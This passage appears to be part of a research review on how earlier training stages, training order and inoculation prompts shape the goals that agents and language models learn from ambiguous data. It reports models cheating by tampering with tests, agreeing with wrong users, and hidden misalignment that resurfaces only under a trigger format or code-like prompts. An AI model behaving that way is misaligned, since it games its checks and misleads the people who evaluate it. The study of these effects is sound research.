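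In the same model, suppose the wall is four times as salient as the coin. If training always puts them together, the wall gets a value of 0.8 and the coin gets 0.2, so the agent prefers the wall when they are apart. But suppose the developers first train the agent in levels that have a coin and no wall. The coin then gets a value of 1. When the developers add the wall next to the coin, the shared position already has the target value, so the wall gets no value and the agent still prefers the coin. The final training levels and the reward are the same in both cases, but the agents learn different goals because they start the final stage with different weights. Psychologists call a similar effect in animal learning *blocking*.

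To test the full method, Brown and Young added 190 pipelines in which some mazes contained a second object that gave no reward. They fitted the model's 57 parameters, which were shared by all 298 agents. For pairs in which an agent had a clear preference, the model identified the preferred object 87.71% of the time, or 79.03% on a measure that excludes episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Both figures come from the agents used for fitting, but the model fitted almost as well when they held out a quarter of the pipelines. When fitted only to single-stage agents, it also did much better than guessing on two-stage agents.

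A version of the model that considered only the last training stage had 77.28% accuracy on the first measure, so earlier stages matter. A version that considered both stages but ignored their order had 87.10% accuracy, nearly as high as the full model's. Order therefore had a small effect overall, although it had a large effect in some pairs of pipelines.

These results show that part of P_T is predictable in a toy setting. Brown and Young used one algorithm, one architecture and one random seed per pipeline, so their data can't show how much an agent's preferences would change if they trained it again. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments suggest the change could be considerable.

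### The same fine-tuning data, different motives

Language models usually go through several stages of training, so an early stage could influence what they learn from a later one. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a task much like the coin game. A model chooses one of five ships for a trading run, and it could pick the most profitable one or the one that best satisfies a charter of rules.

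Before fine-tuning, some models were trained on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. All the models were then fine-tuned on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In new cases where the motives conflicted, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on the profit documents chose profit 92% of the time. The fine-tuning examples were the same, so the difference came from the earlier training.

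This is fairly good evidence that the models have different goals in the behavioural sense. Their choices differed systematically in unseen cases, and the charter-following model kept to the charter even as doing so became more expensive. However, the test covers one artificial task, and a simple rule for picking ships might produce the same choices.

The effect also depended on the training algorithm. In a different model, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34% after supervised fine-tuning but only by 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model did reason in writing, it often cited the charter and then chose profit anyway, so knowing the charter was evidently not enough to make the model follow it.

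### Changing the prompt instead of the reward

*Inoculation prompting* changes what a model learns by altering its training instructions. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested it in four settings using supervised fine-tuning. In one, a user proposes a solution to an arithmetic problem, and the model learns to confirm it and then work through the problem. The user is always right in training, so the examples fit both agreeing only with correct solutions and agreeing with whatever the user proposes.

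Ordinary fine-tuning made the model more likely to agree with users who were wrong. Wichers and colleagues then added a sentence to the training prompts telling the model to treat the user's solution as correct, without changing the responses. After training with most prompts of this kind, the model was less likely to agree with wrong solutions when the sentence was absent. The sentence "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

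*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a mathematical account of the technique. Suppose the model initially gives an unwanted response with probability 0.1, and the training signal favours giving it with probability 0.9. The pressure to change is proportional to log(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2. If an added instruction already raises the initial probability to 0.8, the pressure falls to log(0.9 / 0.8), or about 0.12. Because the instruction already produces most of the unwanted behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to behave that way in response to ordinary prompts.

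It is less clear that the model has acquired a different goal. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used inoculation prompts in reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task where models could cheat by tampering with the test. Two models cheated nearly 100% of the time with the inoculation prompt and almost never without it. The paper concludes that cheating depended on the prompt and that the models had not deeply internalized it.

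Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show how the unwanted behaviour can return. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers consistent with Adolf Hitler's biography. When asked for their name in the format of those examples, models trained without inoculation answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. With inoculation, seven of ten models did so at most 1% of the time. But the rate rose to nearly 100% when the researchers restored the training instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often produced the answer.

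In these experiments, models trained on the same responses with different prompts learn different policies, so changing the prompts changes P_T. The learned policies may still produce the unwanted behaviour under other conditions. The mechanism is unsettled. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions worked much less well than relevant ones, but *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites later work that attributes part of the effect to training with a fixed prompt, whatever its content.

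### How much can more data settle?

If developers can train on situations that distinguish the goals, they may not need a theory of which goal ambiguous training produces. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 ambiguous examples, or 2%, with examples that favoured the other motive. The charter-trained model then followed the charter 13% of the time, down from 90%, and the profit-trained model chose profit 46% of the time, down from 92%. These few examples largely overrode earlier training on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words). The 2% result in CoinRun supports the same conclusion. Minimax-regret training is a method for finding and using such situations.

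In the coin game, this argument is correct if training covers every arrangement and reaches the exact optimum, because P_T then assigns probability 1 to following the coin, whatever the architecture. With partial coverage, each separated arrangement the developers add divides the number of tied policies by three, from 729 to 243, then to 81. After they have added five of the six, three policies remain, and these differ only in what they do in the last arrangement.

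A real network that has learned to go to the coin in the other five arrangements may well do so in that one too. But the objective doesn't require this, since all three policies get the same utility in training. The developers are relying on the network's inductive bias to generalize the behavior to that arrangement.

Models sometimes generalize only partly to rules that their fine-tuning examples don't demonstrate. In another experiment by Baines and colleagues, the charter had seven rules, and unambiguous fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of them. The models learned those five fully. One model followed the other two rules only 53% of the time, even though it had been trained on text about them before fine-tuning, compared with 19% without that earlier training.

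Dubiński and colleagues found a similar gap with GPT-4o. Fine-tuning it on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned it on a mix of harmless conversations and insecure code, with the code making up 20% of the examples. The model then gave harmful answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when they asked for the answers in a code-like format. The harmless conversations had determined how it answered ordinary questions, so a developer who didn't test the code-like format would have found almost nothing wrong.
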